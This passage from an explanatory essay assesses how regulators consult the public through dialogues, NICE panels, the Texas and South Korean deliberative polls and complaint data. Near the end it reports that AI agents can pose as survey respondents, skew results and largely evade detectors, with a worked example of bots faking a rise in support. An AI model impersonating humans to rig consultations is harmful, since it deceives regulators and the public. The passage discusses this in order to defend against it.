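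Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, last revised in January 2018, sets out the principles that sponsors accept. Sponsors must tie the dialogue to a real decision, hold it early enough to affect that decision and be open to changing their minds. Participants advise, while ministers or regulators decide and answer for how they used the advice. The principles also bar sponsors from using a dialogue simply to win support for a policy they have already chosen, though critics have accused the programme of something close to this.

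### From question to report

A public dialogue starts with a question, and Sciencewise prefers broad ones, such as how the country should meet its energy needs, to narrow ones, such as whether to build new nuclear power stations. Participants who are asked only the narrow question can't say that they would prefer an alternative, such as insulating houses.

The sponsor then appoints an oversight group of scientists, campaigners, companies and officials, who check the materials for bias before the public sees them. Industry bodies sat on this group when the health body NICE ran a dialogue in 2023, according to Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens*. The group is a safeguard only if its members disagree with one another and can require the sponsor to make changes.

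Recruiters fill quotas, such as a set number of women over 60 and a set number of people on low incomes. This matches the group to the public on the characteristics the recruiters chose, and it keeps out people who turn up because they already care about the topic. Some self-selection remains, because people can still decline to take part in, for example, two Saturdays of discussion about gene editing.

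Most dialogues bring the same people back several times, so that they can learn at one meeting, think and discuss the issues at home, and weigh trade-offs at the next. In UKRI's *Synthetic biology dialogue* (2010), 160 people across London, Llandudno, Newcastle and Edinburgh each attended three meetings. They read prepared materials and questioned scientists and social scientists, while the organisers interviewed 41 stakeholders separately. Two participants from each place then attended a final workshop.

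Afterwards the contractor's analysts go through notes or transcripts, sort what people said into themes and write a report. A different firm evaluates the dialogue, which UKRI (2025) makes a condition of Sciencewise funding. The evaluator usually starts early enough to suggest corrections while the dialogue is still running. The evaluation of a recent dialogue on ultra-processed food cost £22,507.50, according to UKRI's *Evaluation of a Sciencewise public dialogue on Ultra Processed Foods*.

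### Why 23 people can supply reasons but not percentages

A good dialogue report sets out participants' reasons, the conditions they would attach to a policy, what they would not accept under any conditions, and where and why they disagreed. It should not estimate what percentage of the population holds each view, although readers often want this.

Suppose 12 of 23 participants, or 52%, favour a proposal. Even if the organiser had drawn them at random, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so true support could be between a third and nearly three quarters. Recruiters who fill quotas do not draw at random, so even that margin is a guess. Participants also influence each other. One persuasive person can sway everyone at a table, and eight similar answers then contain much less information than eight independent ones.

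Small groups do much better at collecting reasons. If one person in ten holds a particular worry, the chance that at least one of 23 randomly chosen people holds it is 91%, but only 21% if one person in a hundred does. A dialogue will therefore probably find the common reasons and miss many of the rare ones, including those of people with rare diseases or unusual jobs, unless the recruiter looks for such people.

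Sciencewise describes dialogue in its principles as not fully representative, yet also promises "strong indications of how the public at large feels about certain issues". That promise is reasonable when nearly everyone in several separate groups ends up agreeing, but it is too strong when participants are divided.

### Two decades of panels at NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost. When NICE approves one, the health service in England must by law provide it to eligible patients, so NICE's decisions are binding, like a regulator's. NICE saw early on that many of these decisions depend on values, and it reasoned that its experts had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own values on patients and taxpayers. In 2002 it set up a standing Citizens Council, whose members served for three years, with a third leaving each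 year.

A standing panel saves the cost of recruiting and teaching new people for every topic. The Global Food Security programme, for example, budgeted £250,000 for the first year of a 600-person panel that worked on several food questions. But members who meet regularly for years may come to think like the institution that hosts them. In January 2008 NICE's council voted 24 to 2 that the severity of a disease should count in NICE's decisions. NICE put the council's advice into a guideline on social value judgements, which described NICE's approach until January 2020, as Charlton (2021) explains in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*.

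The replacement, NICE Listens, recruits new people for each topic and has run four dialogues.

| Topic | Date | People | Workshops | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health inequalities | 2021 | 28 | Several | Recommendations on how NICE should act |
| Environmental sustainability | 2022 | 23 | 3 | Recommendations on supporting the health service's net zero target |
| Choosing topics for guidance | 2023 | 56 | 5 | Fed into the framework NICE uses to choose topics |
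| Severe disease | 2025 | 23 | 4 | Informing a larger survey |

The 2023 dialogue, which Sciencewise supported, cost £131,180, or about £2,300 per participant. At least 51 of the 56 participants attended each of the five workshops, which were held over two months. The dialogue's effect on NICE's topic choices is hard to isolate because its findings were one of several inputs to a new framework.

The 2025 dialogue on severity shows much more clearly what participants contribute. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. At the time, it normally accepted costs of up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients lose enough healthy life to the disease. A drug costing £50,000 per QALY would ordinarily fail, but with the 1.7 weight its cost counts as about £29,400 per QALY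 and it can pass.

Thirty people started the four workshops, two online and two in person, and 23 completed the full ten hours. Many accepted from the beginning that severe illness deserved extra weight. Then they learned that approving a treatment brings the health service no extra money, so paying for it displaces something else, and that NICE does not know what is displaced. Very few had realised this. By the end, many wanted the extra weight to be used infrequently and only for highly effective treatments. Most did not want it used for treatments that prolong the lives of older people who are already dying, and many thought palliative care mattered more for them.

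The participants never agreed on some points. Many wanted to favour younger patients but then balked at older people losing out, and a few thought that considering age at all was discrimination. Most opposed giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, but a small number of younger participants from ethnic minorities strongly supported it. Their view would barely have registered in a poll of 23 people, whereas the dialogue report includes their argument that fair healthcare requires more equal outcomes.

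Some participants suggested raising the normal price limit instead of making so many exceptions to it, but the sponsor had put the limit outside the dialogue's scope, and NICE gave them only enough information about it to discuss the weights. On 1 December 2025, after the last workshop, the government announced that the limit would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026. Ministers had not agreed the change when the group met, so nobody misled the participants, but the group had spent ten hours on the smaller of two connected decisions.

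The weights may still change. NICE and the health ministry have commissioned a larger survey that builds on the dialogue and could inform the weights, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

Other British regulators have also used dialogues. Involve's *How can the public inform science and technology policy?* reports that the Health Research Authority recognised the value of a dialogue when it drafted guidance on linking patients' data to stored human tissue. Involve runs Sciencewise, however, so it has an interest in presenting dialogues as useful.

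### The dialogue that never met

An outside lobby would struggle to fill a dialogue with its supporters, because recruiters choose who comes. The sponsor can bias the result more easily, and without lying, when it picks the question, approves the materials, hires the contractor or publishes the summary. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), the UK's food regulator, ran into trouble over the question and the contractor before any workshop took place.

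In 2009 the Labour government asked the FSA to lead a dialogue on genetically modified (GM) food. In September the agency announced a steering group chaired by John Curtice, a political scientist, according to FoodNavigator's *UK to explore consumer views on GM food* (2009). The group started work in November and had a year to finish. Its vice-chair was Brian Wynne of Lancaster University, who had advised the House of Lords inquiry that led to Sciencewise. Its members included Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK.

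Wallace resigned on 26 May 2010, the day before the group was due to approve a £450,000 contract and £50,000 for evaluation. Her letter, which the campaign site GMWatch reprinted in *FSA set to waste half a million plus on PR exercise* (2010), cited documents released under freedom of information law. They showed that an industry association had met the FSA the previous September and then asked it to present GM crops as one option in the wider context of food security. She also quoted the bid from the research firm Ipsos MORI, which disclosed that a branch of the firm was helping an agrochemical company improve its image.

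On 27 May the FSA's chair, Lord Rooker, spoke to the steering group. By Wynne's account, he called the public "anti-science" and insisted that the dialogue was about GM. Wynne resigned on 31 May, and his letter became public on 2 June. In the letter, as reproduced in GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010), he complained that officials had refused to take part and answer the public's questions. The FSA had offered only a group of officials who would circulate the findings afterwards. He argued that without someone to answer questions, the exercise was research on the public and should not be called a dialogue.

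The agency replied that it was "neither pro- nor anti-GM" and that the other members would carry on, Fruitnet reported. But the new coalition government, which had taken office in May, was reviewing the project. On 16 September the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the project would not continue "in its current format" and that the government would review earlier dialogues instead, according to FoodNavigator's *UK calls off public dialogue on GM* (2010).

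The resignations came before the cancellation, but nobody has shown that they caused it, and Willetts did not mention them. Farmers Weekly's *GM dialogue project abandoned* reports that officials had asked the incoming ministers whether they wanted to continue. The government was also looking for savings.

The two letters are partisan accounts, and Wallace's organisation campaigned against GM crops. Together, though, they raise a problem that Sciencewise's advice on framing does not solve: a broad question can favour the sponsor as much as a narrow one. Wynne wanted the dialogue to start from global food security, in line with the principle of asking broad questions. Industry also wanted that context, because it makes GM crops look like part of a solution. Wallace objected that the FSA treated the context as settled and would not let people debate it. Thompson and Millstone, in *The Limits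 of Sound Science*, drew the lesson that the opening question itself needs open and critical scrutiny. One practical test is whether participants may reject the premise and have the report record this.

### Does dialogue build consent?

The GM affair fitted scholars' existing suspicion that governments use dialogue to make people comfortable with technologies those governments have already decided to support. Pallett, a geographer who spent 2013 observing Sciencewise and interviewed 27 people in and around it, found that most departments had regarded it as a communications initiative. Sciencewise's own staff disagreed about whether a dialogue was research or a democratic act. Pallett also cites Alexander Bogner's phrase "laboratories of participation" for exercises so tightly controlled that their results have little relevance outside the room.

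One project that Pallett followed shows this control. About 50 academics and policymakers spent a day cutting a long list of emerging issues to 30. Ipsos MORI then ran three six-hour public workshops based on the experts' list. Participants could debate and rank the issues and had a short slot for their own ideas, but they had little chance to challenge what the experts had written. The results were then presented at a one-hour meeting in Parliament, attended by two Lords and one MP. One of the Lords concluded that policymakers should choose the issues next time. Pallett found no evidence that any of the organisations took the ideas further.

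Sciencewise answers that the public is not anti-science and that dialogues change policy. Weeks, its director, points to the technique for preventing mitochondrial disease with genetic material from three people, which Parliament legalised in 2015. In her view, a dialogue "had increased the acceptability of the technique" because it brought out people's ethical concerns and regulators wrote rules that addressed them. A critic could read the same words as an admission that the dialogue was meant to win acceptance. Which reading is right depends on whether the rules changed because of what participants said or participants just grew used to the idea. An evaluator could find out by comparing the sponsor's draft policy from before the dialogue with the final version, and by asking what result would have made the sponsor drop the plan.

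The evaluators have not always had that freedom. Pallett found that evaluations were also used to show the government that it was getting value for money, which discouraged people from admitting failures. In *Review of a BIS/Sciencewise-ERC Project*, Watermeyer, Rowe and colleagues (2012) report that, as evaluators, they could not speak to the project's interviewees, could send only one observer to its workshop and could not hand out a questionnaire on the day. Few people replied to the one they emailed later. The project was not typical, because by then it had turned from a dialogue into research on how organisations govern science. Sciencewise did publish the criticism.

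The programme as a whole is being evaluated again. In 2025 Sciencewise advertised for an independent evaluator to work until November 2027 on a budget of £45,000, about 2% of what Involve receives to run the programme. It wanted the evaluator to help increase the programme's impact as well as measure it, which gives the evaluator a reason to judge that impact favourably.

### Faster, larger and partly automated

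Critics also often complain that public dialogues cost too much and involve too few people. The RSA's *Rethinking Public Dialogue* (2025) evaluates nine experiments that ran between August 2022 and July 2023, each with £60,000 from UKRI. One put an interactive model fridge in a community food hub and drew about 180 people into conversations about food, cost and climate over breakfast and lunch. They included people with little English who might never have signed up for a workshop. In this format, the organisers gave up control over who took part and most of the time a workshop allows for learning.

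Another pilot, Time is on My Side, had an AI moderator run online discussions about Britain's income gap among 200 people. If the pilot spent only its grant, it cost £300 a person, compared with £2,300 at NICE in 2023. Participants liked the moderator. Sessions lasted from 75 to 165 minutes, and people in the longer ones changed their opinions more and ended less certain. Organisers who shorten sessions to save money may therefore lose some of this effect, and even 165 minutes is little more than a quarter of the time the NICE group had in 2025. Two hundred people are enough to start counting opinions, provided that the organiser selects them at random.

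AI can also draft the group's conclusions. In the Habermas Machine, participants write their opinions, a language model drafts statements the group might share, and the model revises them after participants rank and criticise them. According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), people in a large British study preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The model is also faster than a facilitator and can take in hundreds of opinions, which a facilitator could not. But a statement everyone can accept tends to leave out their disagreements, which may be what a regulator most needs to know. NICE tells its contractors that it does not expect a consensus and wants the reasons behind divergent conclusions. The older system Pol.is is better suited to showing disagreement. People vote on short statements written by other participants, and software maps the clusters of opinion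 without trying to merge them.

All these methods need people to read, write and come back. Low and colleagues built a public website, Habermolt, that removes this requirement by having an AI agent deliberate for each user. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It joins debates on its own schedule, writes an opinion in the user's name, proposes statements for the group to adopt and ranks the other participants' statements. A voting rule that compares the statements in pairs picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

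By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively, where 1 means the same content. In one debate, 36 of 54 notes-only opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the model used its own views where it had little information about the user's.

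A regulator could consult a million such agents overnight, but this would bring back some of the problems of the open docket, because people choose whether to create an agent and one sponsor could create thousands. Better models may copy their users more faithfully, but those users still would not have been through the workshops. Before the NICE dialogue, agents for its participants would have reported that severe illness deserves extra weight, because many of them thought so until they learned what that would displace.

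## Deliberative polls: measuring opinion before and after learning

A public dialogue can show a regulator why people hold their views, but not what percentage hold them. A deliberative poll is meant to measure those percentages by putting the same questions to a random sample of people before and after they learn about an issue. James Fishkin, a political scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, devised the method. The British broadcaster Channel 4 funded the first two polls, on crime and on international issues.

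Fishkin was responding to an old complaint that people answering surveys will give an opinion on almost anything, including matters they have never thought about. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse, who made the idea famous in the 1960s, relied partly on a survey question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Three decades later, Texas used deliberative polls to find out what people would think about electricity if they knew more about it.

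### A weekend on electricity

In the mid-1990s each monopoly utility in Texas had to file a plan for meeting future demand, and the state's Public Utility Commission required it to take customers' preferences into account. According to UT Austin, the commission wanted scientific samples of people who had first had a chance to become informed. The utilities' usual methods could not provide this. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) explain in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* that focus group members learned little and were too few to be representative, while people at public meetings knew a great deal, but mostly because they worked for interests with a lot at stake. Between 1996 and 1998, eight utilities held deliberative polls instead.

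Each utility began with a telephone survey of roughly 800 to 1,500 randomly chosen customers. This gave it a baseline to compare with the later results, including the views of people who then declined to come. At the end of the call, the interviewer invited the customer to the event. The utilities paid $50 for agreeing and another $100 to $150 for attending and filling in the final questionnaire. They also covered hotels and meals, and transport for people who lived far away. An environmental advocate told Galbraith and Price, who wrote a history of wind power in Texas, that organisers would even pay for a babysitter. Payment and practical help attract people with no particular interest in electricity, who would not reply to an open consultation.

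Participants received a briefing in advance with the main arguments for and against each option. A committee of consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial customers prepared it, and all of them had to accept that it was fair, even if they disagreed about energy. The committee also approved the questionnaire and the expert panels, so no single interest, including the utility paying for the event, could slant them unnoticed. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, credit these committees with the polls' legitimacy. Some people disputed whether utilities should act on the results, but nobody seriously challenged the process.

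At the event, organisers assigned people at random to groups of 12 to 20 so that friends and neighbours did not talk only to each other. Each group had a trained moderator. The groups discussed the options and prepared questions, which they put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus.

Finally, each person filled in, on paper, the same questionnaire they had answered by phone. Because the wording was identical, it could not explain any change in their answers. People may answer differently on paper than by phone, but Luskin and colleagues expected this effect to be minor.

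### What people learned and what they changed

Participants' opinions changed, and the share of factual questions they answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points on average across the eight polls. They did worse on a few questions. In Shreveport, for example, the share who knew which group of customers uses the most electricity fell from 53% to 40%.

| Measure | Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
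| Knew which energy source produces most of the electricity | Corpus Christi | 20% | 68% |
| Would pay something extra for renewable energy | All eight polls | 52% | 84% |
| Wanted the utility to use more renewable energy | Houston | 51% | 76% |
| Importance of using the cheapest fuel, out of 10 | Corpus Christi | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Importance of using renewable energy, out of 10 | Corpus Christi | 9.0 | 8.6 |

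The table shows that after the events more customers wanted some renewable energy, but in many of the polls fewer wanted their utility to pursue it first. The share putting renewables first had been more than half, and it sometimes fell sharply, while the share putting energy efficiency first rose in every poll. Participants had learned that wind and solar power could not then meet all of a utility's needs, that using a lot of either would be expensive, and that helping customers to waste less electricity was cheap and easy. They still wanted some renewable energy because they had also learned that a couple of dollars a month from everyone would pay for a useful amount of wind power.

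The median amount people said they would add to their monthly bill for renewables ranged across utilities from $1 to $5 before the events and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. People who had offered a lot tended to lower their figure, and people who had offered nothing tended to raise it. Lehr and colleagues warn that customers generally spend less than they tell pollsters they would, and treat the amounts only as a guide to which options people preferred.

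Answers about values changed less than answers about options. In the polls that asked, 69% to 75% of customers considered global warming at least somewhat serious beforehand, and the events hardly changed this. One would expect this if people kept their values and learned which options served those values. The main exception was low cost, which became less important to participants, in some polls by a wide margin. Some may have rated it highly at first because they assumed that cleaner options would cost far more than they did.

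The averages hide large differences by education. Participants in four polls considered whether all customers should share the cost of renewable energy or only volunteers should pay. After deliberating, 36% of those with the least schooling wanted to spread at least some of the cost, compared with 81% of those who had been to graduate school, a gap seven points wider than before the events. A regulator that read only the overall figure would miss that support was lowest among the people most likely to struggle with a higher bill.

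### From the polls to the wind farms

Pat Wood, the commission's chairman, sat on the expert panel at the first event, in the petrochemical port of Corpus Christi. One participant told him that Texas should have a law to encourage renewable energy. Wood replied that the market would supply renewable energy if people wanted it. The man slammed his hand on the podium, and the room growled in support. Wood, who had associated wind power with Californians in sandals, told Galbraith and Price that the weekend "really opened my eyes".

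Utilities then began to include renewable energy in their plans, usually spreading the cost across all customers. When opponents challenged Central Power and Light's plan to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills for a wind farm, the company consulted its poll participants again, more than a year after the event. They found the charge acceptable and suggested that the company might do more. This is some evidence that their opinions lasted, though the company wrote the explanation of the project and asked only people who had attended the weekend event.

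In 1999 the Texas legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition and required sellers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, developers had installed more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity in the state.

Lehr and colleagues themselves write that it would be "disingenuous" to attribute these changes to the polls alone. Texas is windy, the technology was improving, and by 1999 bids for new wind projects could compete with fossil fuel plants. McGrath (2020), in *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas*, adds that ranchers and oil producers had realised there was money in wind. George W. Bush, then governor, had also told Wood to "get smart on wind" before the Corpus Christi event.

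Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. *Listening to Customers* has four authors, three of whom had organised the Texas polls, and Guild, Lehr and Thomas (2003) reported that summer on a similar follow-up for a Nebraska utility. Fishkin's research centre received fees for the use of the "Deliberative Polling" trademark. Wood's testimony is more persuasive, because he started as a sceptic and had nothing to sell. It suggests that the polls changed what the regulator believed customers would accept, which made it easier to charge everyone for wind power. Nobody knows how many of the turbines would have been built without the polls.

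### How representative were 200 Texans?

Customers could decline either the interview or the event that followed, so the overall response rate is the share who gave an interview multiplied by the share of interviewees who attended the event.

| Poll | Attempted | Interviewed | Attended | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus Christi | 3,039 | 1,246 (41%) | 216 (17%) | 7% |
| Houston | 2,172 | 847 (39%) | 192 (23%) | 9% |
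| Average of the polls | 2,801 | 42.9% | 18.2% | 7.7% |

Luskin and colleagues describe the overall rate as just under 10%, but their own figures average nearer 8%, and the El Paso records are incomplete. Their other deliberative polls, which started with face-to-face interviews about more engaging subjects than electricity, reached 20% to 35%. Even so, 8% compares well with the best current surveys. The panel that Pew Research Center uses for much of its American polling has a cumulative response rate of 3%.

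A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who take part differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of those who attend support a wind farm, compared with 50% of those who were interviewed but stayed at home. If 18% attend, support among everyone interviewed is 51.8%, so the result among attendees is about 8 points too high. The error equals the difference between the two groups (10 points) times the share who stayed away (82%).

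Because the utilities had interviewed everyone first, Luskin and colleagues could compare attenders with non-attenders. They found statistically significant differences on 16% of 587 survey items, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was only 6% for policy attitudes, but 29% for knowledge of electricity and 27% for opinions of the utility. Attenders were slightly better educated, slightly poorer and less satisfied with their utility, and they knew more to begin with.

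This is only partly reassuring. With about 200 attenders and 950 non-attenders, a difference on a yes-or-no question has to reach nearly 8 percentage points to be statistically significant, so smaller differences could easily have gone undetected. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 57% who never gave an interview.

Deliberative polls are also subject to ordinary sampling error. For a random sample of 200 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 50, such as pensioners, it is about 14 points.

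As in a dialogue, participants influence each other, which widens these margins. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups. With groups of 15 and an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 200 participants give only as much precision as about 118 independent people, and the margin grows to 9 points. A rise from 52% to 84% across eight polls is far too large for sampling error to explain, but a regulator could not reliably tell 48% support from 55% with one such poll.

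### What eight repetitions show

None of the Texas polls had a control group, meaning a second random sample that answered both questionnaires but did not attend the deliberations. By 1999, only a couple of the most ambitious deliberative polls had used one. A control group requires more interviews, and a utility that wants its customers' views has little reason to pay for a test of the method. Luskin and colleagues thought the Texas polls did not need one because nothing notable happened to electricity in Texas between the two questionnaires. This is a fair argument for a shift as large as 32 points, but it would be much weaker for a subject in the news.

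They worried more that the results might depend on accidents, such as one charismatic expert or an odd choice of schedule. Repeating the poll eight times was a good test of this. The panels included 231 experts, of whom 141 appeared only once and none appeared at all eight events. The first event ran from Friday to Sunday and the others were shorter. Yet at every event, average answers changed significantly on between 32% and 52% of the questions. In the first three polls, which used similar questionnaires, no average answer moved significantly in opposite directions in different cities.

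All eight events used the same basic design and much the same kind of committee, and utility managers and regulators were often in the room. If people tend to give more public-spirited answers after a weekend with them, repeating the poll would not have revealed that bias. The polls also tested reading, discussion and expert panels only together, so a regulator that wants a cheaper version can't tell which part to cut.

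Luskin and colleagues examined who changed their minds. Age, income, education and similar characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Participants' starting opinions and how much they knew at the end explained between 28% and 45%, depending on the topic. Part of that is automatic, because someone who starts at the top of a scale can only move down. Better-informed participants moved further than others towards using a mix of energy sources, but less far towards building fossil fuel plants.

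### South Korea's two reactors

Two decades later, South Korea's government used the method for a decision with far more money at stake. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, and in 2017 his government halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By then the project was 29.5% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After an outcry, Moon handed the question of whether to finish the reactors to a nine-member committee, which had three months to run a deliberative poll.

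The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by phone, and 5,981 said they were willing to take part, according to the case archive Participedia. It then drew 500 of them at random within categories of sex, age and, unusually, existing opinion about the reactors. This let it set the mix of opinions beforehand, whereas the Texas utilities could only check afterwards whether attenders had similar opinions to everyone else. The selection did not remove every difference between people who volunteer for a month of study and people who don't.

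Participants had 33 days, a 70-page sourcebook and 11 online lectures, and 471 of them completed the process. Each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook, and half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers in both chapters but not the other arguments. The participants then met for three days in October.

In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. The committee's margin of error was 3.6 points, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. The formula for a simple random sample gives 4.5 points for 471 people, and the committee's margin was probably smaller because it had fixed the mix of starting opinions. The 19-point lead was far larger than either margin, whereas an ordinary poll reported by The Korea Post shortly before the result had found 43.8% for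 abandoning the project and 43.2% for resuming it.

The participants also gave their views on the long-term future of nuclear power, which a simple vote on the reactors would have left out. Power Magazine reported that 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep the current level and 9.7% wanted more. Moon followed both answers by restarting construction, against his own earlier position, and saying the government would build no further reactors.

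Critics said the month was too short for such a large decision. Participants complained about the discussion sessions, which gave groups of nine or ten an hour each time, or about six minutes a person. Groups spent some of that hour agreeing on the one question they could put to each side. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) added that the process gave too little weight to residents near the plant. A national random sample makes this almost inevitable, because with one participant for roughly every 110,000 South Koreans, a town of 50,000 beside the reactors would probably have had no participants. If a decision falls heavily on a few places, the regulator needs another way to hear from the people who live there.

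### Who can tilt the result

As in a public dialogue, the sponsor is better placed than an outside lobby to tilt a deliberative poll. Yet the utilities that sponsored the Texas polls had not foreseen their customers' views. In South Korea, critics had accused President Moon's government of pushing participants towards cancellation by stopping construction first, but the participants rejected his policy.

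Control of the agenda is a subtler risk, which the Texas polls demonstrated by accident. The briefings for the first three polls hardly mentioned competition between electricity companies, because deregulation was not yet a serious political issue. Support for competition still fell at all three, and in Shreveport it dropped from 0.58 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later events covered competition properly, and support rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by amounts too small to be statistically significant. Learning about other topics had apparently made people at the first three polls warier of competition. A sponsor could exploit this by leaving a topic out of the briefing and still asking about it at the end, so regulators should disregard answers on anything the participants did not discuss.

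Advocates can also influence people outside the formal sessions. In Corpus Christi, Karl Rábago, attending for the Environmental Defense Fund, spent a lunch hour flying a kite in a nearby field, and participants remarked on how windy it was.

The order of speakers may matter too. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, studied the Korean participants' written suggestions for what the government should do next. Local residents, companies and land came up 189 times, behind only nuclear power and renewable energy, although the sourcebook and lectures had barely touched on compensation for residents. They traced the theme to a speech shortly before the final questionnaire, in which the campaign against the reactors talked about families asking to be moved away from an existing plant. They concluded that participants had given too much weight to what they heard last.

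They may be right, but participants could already have cared about local residents, and there was no comparison group that heard a different speech. The campaign also lost the vote by 19 points. An organiser could reduce the risk by leaving a gap between the last speeches and the questionnaire, or by having groups hear the speakers in different orders.

### What discussion does to a group

Some critics think that discussion itself distorts opinion, even if the briefing and the experts are fair. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) argued in the Yale Law Journal that members of a group become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the view the group is forming. The discussion then becomes one-sided and the group ends up more extreme than it began, an effect he called polarisation. Others fear that educated or wealthy members will persuade everyone else to adopt their views.

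The developers of deliberative polling tested these claims with data from 21 of their polls, including three from Texas. The data covered 372 small groups and 139 issues, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They scored every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three kinds of change.

| Feared effect | How they measured it | Average size | Share of cases |
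|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Fall in the spread (standard deviation) of a group's opinions | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the starting view of its male, richer or better-educated members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7–48.5% |

A negative average means that groups tended to move towards neutral. A group that starts at 0.60, mildly in favour of something, would typically end at about 0.58. Groups became only slightly more alike in their views, even though the average participant moved by 0.20 on the scale. The developers credit design features such as the random mixing of groups, the private questionnaires and the absence of any vote or push for consensus.

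A contributor to the blog Equality by Lot argued in *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) that people who talk to each other are no longer independent, so one flawed argument can spread through a whole group. The contributor also suspected that Fishkin insists on small-group discussion because he needs large changes of opinion to prove the method's worth. Averages cannot fully answer the first objection, because if a forceful speaker pulls one group up the scale and another pulls a second group down, the two movements cancel out. However, the developers found that most groups clustered close to zero on all three measures, which limits how often this can have happened.

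Independent work mostly supports them on polarisation. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (2019), Esterling, Fung and Lee analysed a large randomised experiment with a new statistical measure of how group members influence each other, and concluded that deliberation persuaded people rather than polarising them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) is more cautious. Its analysis suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments, and that opinions can rearrange in ways that standard measures of polarisation miss.

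The 21-poll test would also fail to detect a slanted briefing. It would push every group in the same direction, which would look like polarisation on issues where people already leaned that way and like moderation on the rest. Across 139 issues, the two effects could nearly cancel out. So the test is good evidence about discussion among participants, but the fairness of the materials still depends on who sits on the committee.

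### Could AI systems take the places?

Bots could not have taken part in a deliberative poll held in person, such as the weekend in a Corpus Christi hotel. But five of the 21 polls met online, as have several more recent ones about AI, and many survey firms now recruit over the internet. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a test of an AI agent he had built to answer online surveys. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He also found that such agents could be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes", according to Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling* (2025).

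Other survey researchers think Westwood overstated the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing one survey is much easier than joining a managed panel, building up a believable history there and escaping its checks for months. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies were probably not written by people. On a 13th platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was 16%, and most of those responses seemed to come from old-fashioned scripts. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, and a Prolific employee also worked on the reply to Westwood. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

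AI respondents are harder for software to detect when someone has tried to hide them. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents playing a detailed character. A better detector could still pick up some of the traces these agents left in their behaviour. In experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them. A lobby group trying to rig a poll would presumably choose or instruct its agents more carefully.

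A deliberative poll is small, so a few fake participants would distort its results. Suppose 20 of 200 participants are bots, and the 180 real people split evenly on a proposal before and after the event. If the bots all oppose it in the first questionnaire and support it in the second, measured support rises from 45% to 55%. The sponsor would report that learning about the proposal had increased support, although support among the real participants had not changed.

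Recruiting people at random offline is the best protection against bots. Pew Research Center posts letters to randomly chosen home addresses, and nobody can volunteer for its panel. In a Pew *Q&A*, its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, estimates that a fraudster could make $30,000 a month with bots on surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 a month as a member of Pew's panel. A lobby group would not be deterred by the low earnings, but it couldn't get its bots invited. An invited person could still let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, so organisers of an online event have good reason to collect the final answers while participants are on camera.

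## Complaint data: what it detects and whom it misses

Complaints describe problems people have had, such as a bank freezing an account or a debt collector chasing a bill the customer had already paid. Unlike in a deliberative poll, the regulator does not choose the subject or recruit participants, so complaints can alert it to problems it would never have thought to ask about. But people choose whether to complain, just as they choose whether to respond to an open consultation, and most people with a grievance never tell a regulator.

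### From web form to enforcement

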